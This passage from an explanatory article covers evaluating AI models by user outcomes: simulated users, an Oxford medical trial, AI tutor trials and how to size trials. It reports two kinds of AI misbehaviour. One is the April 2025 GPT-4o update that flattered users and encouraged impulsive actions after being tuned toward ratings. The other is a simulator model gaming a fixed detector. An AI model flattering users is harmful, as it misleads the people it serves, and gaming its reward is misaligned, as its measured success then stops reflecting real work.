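People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the runs with a score of zero to be successful, and 33% of the runs with a score of one to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither measure is always right, because customers can't see the database and the automatic check doesn't measure how much effort the result took. An evaluator who wants to know about both the work and the customer's experience has to record both measures.

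The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated shop customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

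Developers are building better simulators. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for conveying a user's whole request and for fooling a program that tries to distinguish simulated users from real ones. They kept retraining that program because the model soon learned to exploit a fixed version by writing longer messages in fewer turns. The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced conversations that met their standards 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. More than half of its conversations still failed, even though a conversation counted as natural if it fooled any one of three detectors.

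A simulated user that sounds natural may still give biased feedback. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made a simulated user give one agent more favorable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of checks for simulators detected the bias.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They also recommend reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

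### A medical trial with 1,298 people

A randomized trial led by Oxford researchers provides the clearest evidence that a good model doesn't guarantee good results for its users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having certain symptoms and decide what to do.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

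The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

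The control group did about as well as the people using models on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If the people using models named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time.

Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists had more chances of success, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, which answered the same questions in the same way. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the results, since 20 to 30 people left each group partway through.

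### Where the information went missing

In the transcripts, the models' replies to participants included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, well below the rate when the models were given the full scenario. Participants then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

The first loss happened largely because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

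Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of a possible bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency because the messages were similar, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache started. A test that supplies the full scenario can't show whether an assistant would ask.

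The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed either problem. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

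Simulated patients were not a much better guide to how people would do. When the researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants, it did considerably better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Its results were also far more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

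The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on the level of care. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no relationship to people's scores.

The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more carefully or less carefully than they did. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions. The trial therefore doesn't show how useful today's assistants are for medical advice, but it does show that an evaluator can't assume users will benefit from the information a model can provide.

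### When people like an answer that doesn't help them

In the same trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions. But they had been no more accurate about the level of care and less accurate about the conditions. A developer who looked only at their recommendations would have concluded that the assistant had helped.

Immediate ratings misled OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o on April 25 led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

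The update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the new model slightly "off", but that OpenAI went ahead after positive results from A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ratings probably weren't the only cause. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have combined to make the model flatter users, which is a good reason to test the finished version as well as each change.

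People also liked validating assistants more than an objective one in Naveed and Fain's experiment, and voters on Chatbot Arena favored very positive answers. Ratings are the right measure of whether people enjoy using an assistant, and people won't benefit from one they refuse to use. But whether it helped them has to be judged separately, and often can't be known until days or months later.

### More code, but not as much more software

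Counting what people do with an assistant avoids relying on their opinions, but it still doesn't measure what they achieve. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the upper end, that is more than twice as much activity per release.

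There are several possible reasons. Writing code is only one step in making software, and somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes and test them. Programmers may also use AI for experiments they never intend to release. Each release might contain more improvements than before, in which case the 30% would understate the benefit. But downloads didn't rise to match the activity, so there is little sign that users' demand for the additional software was as large as the increase in activity.

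### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomized trials published in 2026 found that AI tutors helped students in Sierra Leone, made little difference in Tennessee and lowered grades at a US university.

| Place | What students had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor | Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
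| A US university | Access to an AI tutor, across 30 instructors | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. A loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which reports the first trial, describes the gain as more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most, so the gap between students widened, which the average doesn't show. Google also makes the tutor, so an independent repeat of the trial would be useful.

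In Tennessee, the tutor may have done little because few students used it, as Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found in *One Click Away*. A trial like this measures the effect of offering a tutor, which is the choice a school faces. The effect on students who use it can be quite different. If a fifth of students used a tutor and gained 0.25 standard deviations, the average gain across all students would be only 0.05.

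The university result comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares sections of the same course. One possible explanation for the lower grades is that students let the tutor do work they would have learned from. Satisfaction ratings or message counts could easily have missed this, because a student who gets every answer from a tutor may use it constantly and like it.

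The trials differed in the students' age, the subject, the tutor, the teacher's role and the measure of success, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the results to differ. A plausible explanation is that results depend heavily on how a tutor fits into teaching. To test this, researchers could give the same tutor to two groups of classes and have teachers lead its use in only one group.

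### Designing a test of what users achieve

Suppose a city wants to know whether an assistant helps residents apply for housing benefit. Before the trial, it should choose a main outcome and write it down. This might be the share of applications that are complete and correct when they arrive. It should also write down any harm to watch for, such as people wrongly deciding that they don't qualify. Satisfaction and the number of messages are worth recording, but they can't replace the main outcome.

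The comparison group should get whatever help residents would otherwise use, such as the city's website and telephone line. If the control group in the medical trial had received no help, the models might have looked useful. The city should assign people at random, because residents who choose to use an assistant may already be better at filling in forms. It should also count everyone in their assigned group, including those who never opened the assistant.

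The trial has to last long enough for the outcome to appear. For an application, that may be a few weeks. For learning, students should take a test without the assistant, preferably some time after they last used it. A trial that ends when the conversation ends can measure only what users think or intend at that moment.

The sample should include the people who will use the assistant, especially those likely to find it difficult, such as residents who speak little English. For a yes/no outcome, a common rule for the number of people in each group is

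*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected success rate and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives the trial about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. If half of applications are normally correct, detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points takes 400 people per group, and detecting 5 points takes 1,600.

By the same rule, the medical trial, with 600 responses per group, could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points in the level of care but could easily have missed a benefit of 3 points.

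The rule assumes that people's results are independent. Students in one class share a teacher, so 30 classes of 25 students provide less information than 750 students from different classes. If *ρ* is the correlation between classmates' results and *m* is the class size, the sample has to be 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, that means 3.4 times as many students.

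Single-turn tests are still useful alongside a trial. They are cheap and repeatable, so a developer can run them after every change to check whether the model has lost knowledge. They also help explain a disappointing trial result. Bean and colleagues had tested the models alone and knew that they could usually name a relevant condition, so they could look for the problem in the conversations. If the models had failed alone, better questions from the assistant might not have helped.

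### What trials cost and how quickly they age

Paying participants isn't necessarily the largest expense. The 1,298 participants in the medical trial were paid £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, while the 200,000 simulated conversations in the first study of split instructions cost around $5,000. A trial also needs people to write realistic tasks, agree on the right answers, recruit a suitable sample and deal with technical failures. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because the models didn't respond.

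A trial can also be unsafe or impractical. Researchers can't ethically leave people with real emergencies to rely on an untested assistant, which is why Bean and colleagues used invented scenarios. The course of a career or a chronic illness takes years to measure, and by then many other things will have affected it.

Studies of AI are especially likely to be out of date by the time they are published. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released several newer generations of models. Providers can also change a model during a trial, so researchers should use a fixed version where possible and record any changes.

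An old trial can still identify problems to look for, such as users leaving out symptoms, but its percentages may no longer apply. Bean and colleagues published their scenarios, data and code, so another team can repeat the trial with a current model.
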